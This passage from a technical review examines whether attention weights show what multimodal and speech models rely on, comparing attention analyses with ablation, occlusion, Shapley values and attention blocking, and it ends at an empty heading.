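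They tested the second expectation in two ways, neither of which changed the vectors $h_t$. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. One model put much of its attention on the word "waste" in a negative review and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

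In the adversarial test, an optimiser searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They used natural logarithms, so its maximum is about 0.69 instead of 1, and for many texts the divergence was close to that maximum. For the negative review, the optimiser moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

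Some algebra makes this less surprising. For a yes-or-no task, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t c_t\Big), \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the final layer and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The film reviews average 179 words, so 178 weights can vary freely, and keeping the output fixed imposes a single condition on them. If "waste" and "was" both have $c_t = -4.6$, all the attention can move from one to the other and the output stays at 0.01. This could easily happen in an LSTM, where the vector for "was" may contain information about "waste".

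The limit of 0.01 also allows a larger change in the sum when the prediction is confident. Raising the output from 0.01 to 0.02 requires the sum to increase by 0.70, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 requires an increase of 0.04.

Predictions for hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed these predictions considerably, and the optimiser found no very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes clearly indicate the disease. Attention seems to explain a prediction better when the evidence is concentrated in a few places. In speech, it would then explain a prediction based on the brief release of a stop better than one based on a long vowel, where many frames could provide the same evidence.

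### Would a trained model produce such weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the tests with altered weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and the other parts learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce the replacements across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, because the model used a particular set of weights even though other sets may lead to the same prediction.

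"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the tasks need attention at all, by training models with equal weights on every word. On business and world news, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling attention should have little effect when attention adds so little, so the paper drops the news datasets. The loss was larger for film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and diabetes notes (0.775 to 0.706). The paper also compares the differences in attention produced by adversarial training with those between random seeds.

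Next, they trained an LSTM to be an adversary. It had to reproduce the predictions of an ordinary model $b$ while moving its attention away from that model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TV}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation between the two predictions, the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On film reviews, one adversary's attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original's, while its predictions differed by 0.014 on average. Its F1 score was 0.906, slightly above the original's. Entire models can therefore have quite different attention and nearly the same predictions, although Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how far attention can move by treating each text separately.

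The last test checks whether the weights identify useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed different weights on a small network that processes each word independently of its neighbours, and trained it on the same tasks. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
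| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights were better than those the small network learned itself, so the LSTM's attention finds words informative about the task. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film texts but better on both sets of hospital notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the results as evidence that ordinary attention is meaningful and hard to replace.

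The test shows that ordinary attention picks out informative words, but not that the LSTM needed to attend to them. The adversary that supplied the weights itself scored 0.905 on film reviews. An LSTM can therefore classify reviews as well as before while attending to words that are poor evidence on their own, presumably because their vectors contain information from the rest of the text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute much of the disagreement to two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to people, and a faithful one describes what actually produced the output. Showing what a model relies on requires a faithful explanation. Their objection that training might never produce the alternative weights doesn't apply to a comparison of unimodal and multimodal models, since training produced both sets of weights. But their adversarial model is a reason for caution in that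 comparison, because it shows that two trained models can differ greatly in attention and barely in output. The two models might still rely on different words, but their predictions on unaltered texts can't show whether they do.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, in which the LSTM moves information between words before attention is applied. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so its weights play a larger role. But a transformer has many layers and heads, and it computes attention scores differently.

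How well attention weights explain a model's output may depend on how the attention scores are computed. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) measured how much information the vectors that received the most attention contained about the model's output, then did the same for the second most attended, and so on. With additive attention, which uses a small network to compute the scores, an LSTM consistently gave larger weights to more informative vectors. With scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, the weights generally matched the information less well. When weights were nearly equal, their order didn't match the order of information, so small differences between them may mean very little. The models had only one attention layer, and the information measured in the vector at a position may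 have come from other words.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a transformer's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends attention as an explanation for image transformers when the weights are combined across all layers. It argues that the weights come from the same computation that produced the prediction, so they reflect how the model routes information more closely than a gradient calculated afterwards does. It concedes that the combined weights are the same whichever class is being explained. They therefore can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

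*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that raw attention weights are not enough evidence of causal importance and recommends intervening on the heads instead. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also doubts that attention maps are faithful, though it notes that researchers still use them widely for debugging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the argument that different attention weights can produce the same output. All three draw on the 2019 experiments, which by themselves prove little about transformers.

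A middle position is that attention is one part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each attention weight by the positive part of the chosen output's gradient with respect to that weight, so a large weight counts only if raising it slightly would raise that output.

The better case against reading reliance from a transformer's weights comes from how transformers work, and three mechanisms matter most.

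### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and the weight is only one of the two factors that determine how much a token adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has transformed it. Token $j$ adds a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, and they propose using this length in place of the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The paper also reports that in GPT-2, tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors.

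Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within an attention head, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

The discrepancy was largest for the separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph. It received a lot of attention but contributed little, because its vector tended to be short where its weight was large (a rank correlation of −0.69). This fits an earlier study's suggestion that heads attend to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors in BERT but not consistently smaller weights, so an attention profile would miss the difference in length.

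Lengths have limits of their own. Because the weights sum to 1, adding the same vector $c$ to every transformed vector moves the output by $c$, whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\big(f(x_j) + c\big) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) + c$$

If the constant $c$ is long, every attended token appears to contribute a lot, even though moving attention from one to another may barely change the head's output. The bias $b^V$ adds such a constant. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can also cancel. The length of a contribution measures what a token adds to one head's output better than the attention weight does, but it doesn't directly measure the token's effect on the model's final answer.

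### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the clearest case of tokens that receive large attention weights but contribute little content. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found them among image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the same few patches, mostly in the background, whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these patches have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that opens every text, a well-known sink. By Kobayashi and colleagues' length measure, these patches contributed much less than other image tokens, and blocking them hardly affected performance.

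*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) adds that the sinks in the language model are not simply those of the image encoder. The tokens that become sinks are nearly identical from image to image (similarity above 0.95), even before the first layer, so they can carry little information about any particular image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern of background patches that attract attention regardless of the prompt.

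An attention sink at a fixed position in time looks like a preference for certain moments. *Omni-modal Compression can be Surprisingly Simple* reports sinks near the start of the video and the end of the audio in the average attention from the answer on five sets of questions. The clips differ in content, so a peak that remains after averaging probably has more to do with position than content.

The tokens at the peak at the end of the audio may carry information, however. Under a causal mask, the last audio tokens can collect information from the entire recording, whereas the first video tokens can't collect it from the rest of the video. Attention weights alone don't show whether a token summarizes the input or is a sink, which receives high attention but contributes little to the output. Measuring the lengths of the contributions would help distinguish the two.

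Speech recognisers that use language models have attention sinks too. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* finds them in Llama-AVSR whether the input is audio, video or both. The original language model already has the sink on the first token. Others develop as the model learns to recognise speech, on words of the prompt and on the tokens that mark the beginning and end of the audio and video. A model with both inputs has more of these marker tokens, so sinks can form in more places.

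The researchers then trained versions without the additional sinks by penalising similarity between the first token's internal vector and those of all other tokens. With lightly shortened inputs, word error rates hardly changed, going from 2.62% to 2.61% with audio and from 2.26% to 2.22% with both modalities. With heavily shortened video alone, the error rate fell from 45.19% to 34.08%, so sinks can reduce accuracy when a model has few informative tokens.

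Foley and colleagues' recogniser has no opening token or markers. An attention sink could still form on a pause or at the edge of a clip, and they don't report checking for one.

### Layers mix the positions

After the first layer, the vector at a position describes more than the token that entered there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposes attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer, it averages the attention table $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the copy that each position keeps of itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

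$$R = \frac{A^{(L)} + I}{2} \cdots \frac{A^{(2)} + I}{2} \cdot \frac{A^{(1)} + I}{2}$$

Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, both positions attend only to the second token, and in the second layer, both attend only to the first position:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

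The second token's information reached the output through the first position. The attention profile of the last layer is (1, 0), which makes the second token seem irrelevant, but the profile of $R$ is (0.375, 0.625), which gives that token the larger share.

Rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words better than raw attention did, although all three attention measures correlated very weakly with gradients in one of the models. Raw attention in the final layer, the kind Foley and colleagues compared, varied a lot and didn't seem consistent with the predictions.

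Rollout simplifies by assuming that the copy and the attended information always count equally, and by ignoring the lengths of the value vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes later methods that use Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths in the rollout instead of raw attention weights.

Even within one layer, a head's output may not determine its weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that if a sequence is longer than the head's value vectors, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same output. Write the $n$ value vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$ with $d$ columns. One can change the weights by any small $\delta$ for which

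$$\delta V = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

These are $d + 1$ conditions on $n$ numbers, which leaves at least $n - d - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without any effect.

The audio model of Foley and colleagues splits 768 features among four heads, so the number of features per head, $d$, is 192. An average clip has about 290 positions, which leaves at least 97 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without changing its output. In the multimodal model, $d$ is 384, and for a clip of average length there are normally no such ways. A head's output therefore constrains its attention weights more in the multimodal model than in the audio model.

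*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this argument ignores how the weights are produced. A head can produce only the weights that its queries and keys allow, so the dimension of the key vectors matters too. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace. In the audio model, varying the query while the keys stay fixed reaches a 192-dimensional set of weights, out of 289 possible dimensions. Such a set would normally meet the 97-dimensional set of equivalent weights only at isolated points, since 192 + 97 = 289. So the ambiguity exists in principle, but it is probably much smaller in practice than "infinitely many" suggests.

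The mixing of positions is harder to dismiss. *On Identifiability in Transformers* also finds that input tokens mix heavily inside the network, although one can usually still identify the token a vector started from. So a vector can be recognisable as the one for frame 120 even though much of its content comes from other frames.

### What attending to a frame means in a Conformer

In Foley and colleagues' recogniser, the two 31-frame convolutions before the last layer's attention add to this mixing. Together they cover 61 frames (0.62 seconds), about a fifth of an average clip. Attention in the first two layers can bring in information from anywhere else in the clip.

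The phoneme analysis uses a much finer scale. In a 100-millisecond phoneme, each bin is 10 milliseconds wide, but the convolutions alone can blend about 600 milliseconds of input into the vector at that point.

The audio features also carry context before they enter the recogniser. They come from the ninth layer of WavLM, itself a transformer that processes the recording as a sequence, so each feature vector describes more than one instant. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) finds that WavLM uses less context than a transformer trained to recognise phones (individual speech sounds), so a vector doesn't summarise the entire clip. Foley and colleagues then interpolated between these vectors to reach 99 a second, which blends neighbouring vectors further.

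An image network computed each film feature from a single frame, so at the input the film half of the long vector is tied to its moment much more closely than the sound half is. This alone might make the multimodal model's attention more sharply localised, even if the film adds no earlier evidence.

Attending to a frame is therefore not the same as using the sound at that moment. The attention output also passes through another convolution and an LSTM, so it can affect phonemes the model predicts at other positions.

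The 61 frames are an upper limit, and the trained convolutions may use only a few frames near the centre. This can be checked by measuring how strongly each position's vector responds to each input frame, using a method similar to the gradient method that *On Identifiability in Transformers* uses to quantify mixing. If the vectors respond almost entirely to their own frames, the usual reading of the attention plots becomes much more credible.

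### What comparing two models cancels

Comparing two models can remove a bias they share. If an attention sink at the first frame takes 0.3 of the attention in each model, subtracting one raw attention profile from the other cancels the sink. Its only remaining effect is to make the differences at other frames 30% smaller than they would be without it. But if the multimodal model's sink is at the last frame instead, the total variation distance between the profiles is 0.3 even if the two models distribute the remaining attention identically.

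Value vectors cause a similar problem. If their lengths are the same in both models, a moment that gains attention also contributes more. Feature concatenation gives little reason to expect equal lengths, because the transformed vector at moment $j$ is the sum of an audio part $a_j$ and a film part $v_j$:

$$\lVert a_j + v_j \rVert^2 = \lVert a_j \rVert^2 + \lVert v_j \rVert^2 + 2\,a_j \cdot v_j$$

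The audio model has only the first term, and training the two models separately can change that term too. Suppose the audio model gives the start and middle of a vowel weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and both vectors have length 1. The multimodal model gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the vectors have lengths 1 and 3 respectively. The start gets more attention in the multimodal model, but its share of the total weighted length falls from 40% to 33%.

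Comparing two models doesn't cancel out the mixing of neighboring frames either. Both of Foley and colleagues' models have convolutions of 31 frames, but each model learned its own filters, so the same attention peak can reflect a narrow stretch of the recording in one model and a wide stretch in the other. Training more copies would not solve these problems. If video regularly moves an attention sink or lengthens certain value vectors, attention will shift in every copy, and by more than the difference between retrained copies, even if the model still relies on the same moments.

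A comparison controls for more when the input is added to a model that is already trained. Under a causal mask, the tokens before the added input keep the same value vectors. New marker tokens can still become attention sinks, so it is useful to separate sink tokens from the rest, as Kang and colleagues do. They compute the share of a head's attention to the image that falls on non-sink tokens, and heads with a large share tend to focus on the relevant region.

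For two separately trained recognisers, one can repeat the comparison without further training by replacing the attention weights with Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths and rescaling each profile to sum to 1. If the multimodal model's peak at the start of the *a* disappeared, the original peak would have reflected a large weight on a short vector. If the peak remained, value lengths would be an unlikely explanation for it, but the convolutions could still have brought the information there from another moment.

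## Measuring reliance by removing inputs or blocking attention

Reliance concerns how an input affects a model's output, so the most direct way to measure it is to change the input and see how the output changes. Researchers drop a whole modality, cover a small part of one, or average the effect over many combinations of missing parts. They can also leave the input unchanged and block the model's attention to it. All of these tests can mislead, mainly because a model may behave unusually with something missing if it wasn't trained that way.

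### Dropping a whole modality

The simplest test is to run a trained model with and without one modality and compare the error rates. In the six audio-visual recognisers that Cappellazzo and colleagues tested on clean speech, removing the video had little effect, but removing the audio raised the word error rate tenfold to a hundredfold for most of them.

The four recognisers whose training had always paired video with sound (Llama-AVSR, its variant Llama-SMoP, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo) failed almost completely on video alone. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training had included lip-reading without sound, did considerably better.

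Video clearly helps Whisper-Flamingo in loud chatter, so its failure on silent video doesn't mean it makes no use of the video. Its training never required it to transcribe silent video, so the failure reflects both the loss of the information in the sound and the effect of an unfamiliar kind of input. This out-of-distribution objection applies to most ways of removing something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that substituting zeros, averages or values from other examples can produce inputs that never occurred in training, so the measured importance may come from how the model handles such inputs.

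The choice of replacement can even reverse a result. Cascone and colleagues replaced sound with silence and video with black frames in nine models that describe videos, then recorded the logit (the score before the softmax) of words for sounds and their sources. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, replacing both inputs raised the median logit from 106.75 to 129.38. The words may not have become more probable, because the logits of competing words may have risen too, but silence and black frames were clearly not neutral. For words that name a sound's source, such as "baby", replacing the sound with silence raised the logit by 1.20 on average, while replacing it with faint white noise lowered the logit by 2.15.

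One remedy is to retrain the model without the input. *BASED-XAI* (2022) cites the argument that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance fell because the removed features were informative or because the input had become unfamiliar. But a retrained model can learn to use other information in place of what was removed. For example, if the lips and the tongue tip both reveal a sound and a recogniser uses only the lips, hiding the lips ruins its performance, but a recogniser retrained without them may do just as well by using the tongue tip.

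In their MRI experiments, Park and colleagues retrained the model without each region. The error rate rose by 0.10 without the tongue body, 0.08 without the larynx and 0.06 without the tongue root, all between the figures for the lips and the soft palate. Each figure estimates how much a region provides that the other five can't replace. Their timing tests have the same limitation because they also used retraining. Halving the frame rate raised the error rate by 0.20 for raw video and by 0.03 for average brightness in the six regions. This shows how much worse a model does when it learns from video with a lower frame rate, but not how much the original recogniser relied on fast movements. *Lluna* (2026), which scores modalities by removing them from one fixed model, also distinguishes a model's use of a modality from the effect of retraining without it.

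Another remedy is to include incomplete inputs in the original training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that this makes such inputs much less unfamiliar to a model, however the missing parts are filled in. A third remedy is to use realistic replacements. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate altered images and texts that change a classifier's prediction, and measure contributions relative to those. The measured contributions therefore depend on which alterations the search finds.

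### Covering part of an input

Dropping a modality can't show which parts of it matter. In an occlusion test, the experimenter covers one small piece at a time and measures how far the output moves. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, applied this to medical models that combine images with text or patient data. They divide modality $i$ into $h_i$ pieces, such as image patches, single words or table entries. For patient $k$, $p_0^k$ is the model's output vector on the full input and $p_{i,l}^k$ its output with piece $l$ covered. The contribution $m_i$ is the modality's share of all the changes:

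$$d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\lVert p_0^k - p_{i,l}^k\rVert_1, \qquad m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

The image's average colour replaces a covered image patch, and an average over the dataset replaces a covered number. The table gives the image's share. ResNet is a convolutional image network and ViT is an image transformer. Either Llama 2 or a small network processes the text or patient data.

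| Model | Chest X-ray and report | Photograph of the retina and patient data | Tumour outline from a CT scan and patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and Llama 2 | 0.18 | – | – |
| ViT and Llama 2 | 0.13 | – | – |
| ResNet and small network | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| ViT and small network | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Gapp and colleagues call the 0.02 and the 0.00 unimodal collapses, meaning that the model uses practically only one of its inputs. The accuracy on the tumour data fits this. The model with a share of 0.00 put about 60% of patient pairs in the right order of relapse, compared with 68% for the same type of image network without the patient data.

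The less extreme values depend heavily on the size of the pieces. The 0.59 for chest X-rays comes from covering 196 image patches and individual words. When Gapp and colleagues divided the image and the report into 16 pieces each, the image's share in the same model fell to 0.24, so the text dominated. The formula adds up the effects of all the pieces, and cutting a modality more finely changes both the number of effects and their size. Gapp and colleagues recommend 16 pieces for this dataset as a rule of thumb.

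Covering one piece at a time also misses duplicated evidence. If a shadow on an X-ray spans two patches and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering just one doesn't change the diagnosis. The same can happen when a long vowel spans two segments of a recording.

### Shapley values

The effect of removing one input depends on which others are present. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over all the possibilities. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$, out of $n$ inputs in the set $F$, is

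$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what input $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the inputs.

Two inputs, audio and video, can be added in two orders. Suppose a recogniser gives the word "roll" a log-probability of −6 with neither input, −1 with audio, −3 with video and −0.5 with both. If audio comes first, it adds 5 and video then adds 0.5. If video comes first, it adds 3 and audio then adds 2.5. Each input's Shapley value is its average gain over the two orders, which is 3.75 for audio and 1.75 for video. These sum to 5.5, the total gain from having both.

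Dropping one modality at a time from the full model would give only 2.5 for audio and 0.5 for video. The other 2.5 of the total gain doesn't appear, because either modality can supply it. Hasić and colleagues report this overlap separately as an interaction:

$$I = v(\{A,V\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{V\}) + v(\emptyset) = -0.5 + 1 + 3 - 6 = -2.5$$

Shapley values split the interaction equally, so audio gets $5 - 1.25$ and video gets $3 - 1.25$. The interaction is positive when two inputs are useful mainly together, as in exclusive-or.

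This kind of overlap is common in real models. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Cascone and colleagues found a median interaction of −3.43 logits between audio and video. Silencing the audio hardly changed the logit of words for sound sources. But when they traced the logit to the positions the model reads, they found that the contribution from audio positions fell by 0.66 while the contribution from video positions rose by 0.69. Dropping the audio without this tracing would have suggested that the audio played no part.

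A single Shapley value can hide interactions between inputs. In one task in *Lluna*, subtitles had an average contribution close to zero (−0.007, in units of natural log-probability), but positive interactions of about 0.029 with both sound and picture. Shapley values also don't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since computing them requires running the model on many incomplete inputs.

### Six speech recognisers in noise

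*Dr. SHAP-AV* (March 2026) applies Shapley values to the six recognisers mentioned above. Cappellazzo and colleagues treat every audio and video feature vector as a separate input. In the three recognisers built on language models, a three-second clip has about 75 of these, and therefore $2^{75}$ possible combinations. The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations, set the missing features to zero, and recorded the log-probability of each token the recogniser had written. With $\phi_{j,t}$ for the contribution of feature $j$ to token $t$, the audio's share is

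$$\text{audio share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{audio}}\sum_t |\phi_{j,t}|}{\sum_{j}\sum_t |\phi_{j,t}|}$$

Cappellazzo and colleagues used two benchmarks, LRS3 (TED talks) and LRS2 (BBC programmes), and added background chatter at different levels. On clean LRS3 speech, the audio share was 63–73% for most of the recognisers. At −10 dB, where the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech, it was still 38–46%. Auto-AVSR's audio share stayed near 57% at every noise level. They attribute this to its fusion method, which applies the same learned weights however poor the sound is.

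The audio shares on LRS2, for the four recognisers with versions trained for it, were:

| Recogniser | Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the balance between modalities is a property of each architecture, but Whisper-Flamingo is an exception. At −10 dB, its audio share was 88% on LRS2 and 40% on LRS3. They suggest that its video encoder, which was tuned on LRS3, works poorly on LRS2. If so, the balance would also depend on training data.

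The balance between audio and video can also shift as a recogniser produces its transcript. The researchers divided the transcripts of the 20 longest utterances, about six seconds each, into five stages. On clean speech, the audio share rose from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR. In heavy noise, their audio share fell towards the middle of the transcript and then rose strongly, perhaps because the words already written help the model interpret the noisy sound. In AV-HuBERT, the audio share varied by less than three percentage points.

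Another analysis comes closer to measuring which moments a model relies on, without using attention weights. It divides the input and the transcript into ten time bins each and measures how much each input bin contributes to each part of the transcript. Early sound and video contributed mainly to early words, and late sound and video to late words. In AV-HuBERT, this pattern was weaker at −10 dB but still visible.

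Music and environmental sounds shifted the balance towards video less than chatter did, and were easier for the models to handle. The effect of an utterance's length varied between models. Accuracy had little influence. At the same noise level, the audio share typically differed by only three to seven points between well and badly recognised clips, whereas changing the noise level could shift it by up to 27 points.

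The 38–46% at −10 dB may overstate how much useful evidence the recognisers get from the sound. Because the formula uses absolute values, sampling error always adds to a feature's contribution. Suppose the audio is useless, but sampling error gives each audio feature an average absolute value of 0.1, while each video feature has 0.3. With equal numbers of audio and video features, the audio share would be 25% instead of zero. Cappellazzo and colleagues note that smaller samples gave more variable results, particularly in heavy noise. The absolute values also count sound that pushes the recogniser towards the wrong word, which the recogniser does rely on but would do better without.

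On clean speech, the video's share is 27–37%, even though dropping the video in the ablation barely mattered. The results differ because most of the sampled combinations used to calculate the share lack some of the audio, so the video can fill the gaps. The ablation drops only the video, so it measures what the video adds to complete audio.

The researchers argue that setting missing features to zero is acceptable because they do it the same way for every model. However, the ablation showed that some models handle missing inputs better than others, so comparisons of one recogniser at different noise levels are more trustworthy than comparisons between recognisers.

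### Blocking and boosting attention

One can also keep the whole input and block the model's access to part of it. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle. The models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using a fixed form of words. For each generated token $t$, the researchers added up the attention to every chunk $c$ of the input, such as the image or the puzzle, and averaged over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

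$$\alpha_t(c) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in c} A_t^{(\ell,h)}[t,j]$$

Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at its answer. In between, the models attended more to the instruction. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the first token of the prompt, a formatting marker, received about 0.3 of the attention throughout, as an attention sink would. Gupta and colleagues therefore subtract each chunk's average attention, leaving only the changes from token to token.

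They then blocked attention to the image in two ways. The simpler block stops only the token being generated from attending to the image. The full block also stops the tokens after the image from attending to it, so they can't pass its content on. Fruit names were correct in the following percentages of cases:

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
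| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Simple, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Full, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Full, during the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The models need the image when they name the fruit, but blocking it during the words before the name does no harm. This supports interpreting the peak in attention as reliance on the image, at least for this task.

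Accuracy under the full block is above zero partly because models guess common fruits. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often answered "apple" or "banana". The Qwen models sometimes recovered a few words later, with answers such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

The smallest model's results are a reason to be cautious about the method. Its accuracy was much higher under the full block than under the simple one (31.1% against 6.4%), even though the full block removes more information. Under the simple block, the model more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle, such as "money". The simple block therefore does more than withhold information. It seems to put the model in a state its training didn't prepare it for, which is the out-of-distribution problem again.

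Blocking the first token, which received 0.3 of the attention, did no harm. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.1% on fruits and from 3.8% to 13.6% on puzzles. With the block, the model also named a fruit every time, up from 93.8% of the time, which accounts for most of the gain on fruits. Other harmless blocks also raised fruit accuracy to about 71%, so the run without a block may have differed from the others in some other way too.

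Blocking other chunks caused more specific failures. When Gupta and colleagues blocked the instruction just after the sentence about the fruit, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered the puzzle in 0.2% of cases instead of 83.9%. Without access to its own previous words, the model repeated phrases in loops such as "the fruit in the fruit in the fruit".

They also tried the reverse, multiplying the attention to a chunk by a factor $\beta$ and rescaling all weights to sum to 1. The chunk's attention then grows by a factor of

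$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{1 - \alpha + \beta\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is its original share. They used this on pictures whose captions get a spatial relation wrong, for example by placing a cake behind an apple instead of in front of it. The model had to state both relations. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the image held 7.6% of the attention, so $\beta = 50$ gives a $\gamma$ of 10.6 and raises the image's share to about 80%.

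Boosting attention to the image when the model stated the relation in the picture, and to the text when it stated the relation in the caption, raised the rate of fully correct answers from 21.3% to 49.8%. Boosting attention to the image throughout lowered the rate to 8.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the right chunk at the right time, improved only from 50.7% to 53.4%, and boosting its attention to the image throughout lowered its rate to 16.1%. Changing attention can evidently change answers a great deal, but more attention to the image helps only when the model is stating the relation in the picture.

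### Does attention predict the effect of removal?

Cascone and colleagues tested this directly in three of their models. For 518 to 547 words per model, they compared the attention share of each modality with how much the word's logit fell when they obscured that modality. The correlations were:

| Model | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 0.13 | 0.32 |
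| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

These correlations use attention averaged over all layers. With the last layer alone, the correlation for audio fell to 0.02 in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B but rose to 0.45 in VideoLLaMA2.1. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vectors raised the audio correlations in these two models to 0.54 and 0.52 but didn't improve the video correlations. The weak results for MiniCPM-o may be due more to how its inputs were replaced than to attention, because silence had such odd effects on that model.

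In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, attention correctly picked which modality mattered more for 85–86% of words, but it identified at most 11% of the words for which audio mattered more. Always answering "video" would have been right for 85% of words, so any test of attention needs a simple baseline like this one.

### A test for the original question

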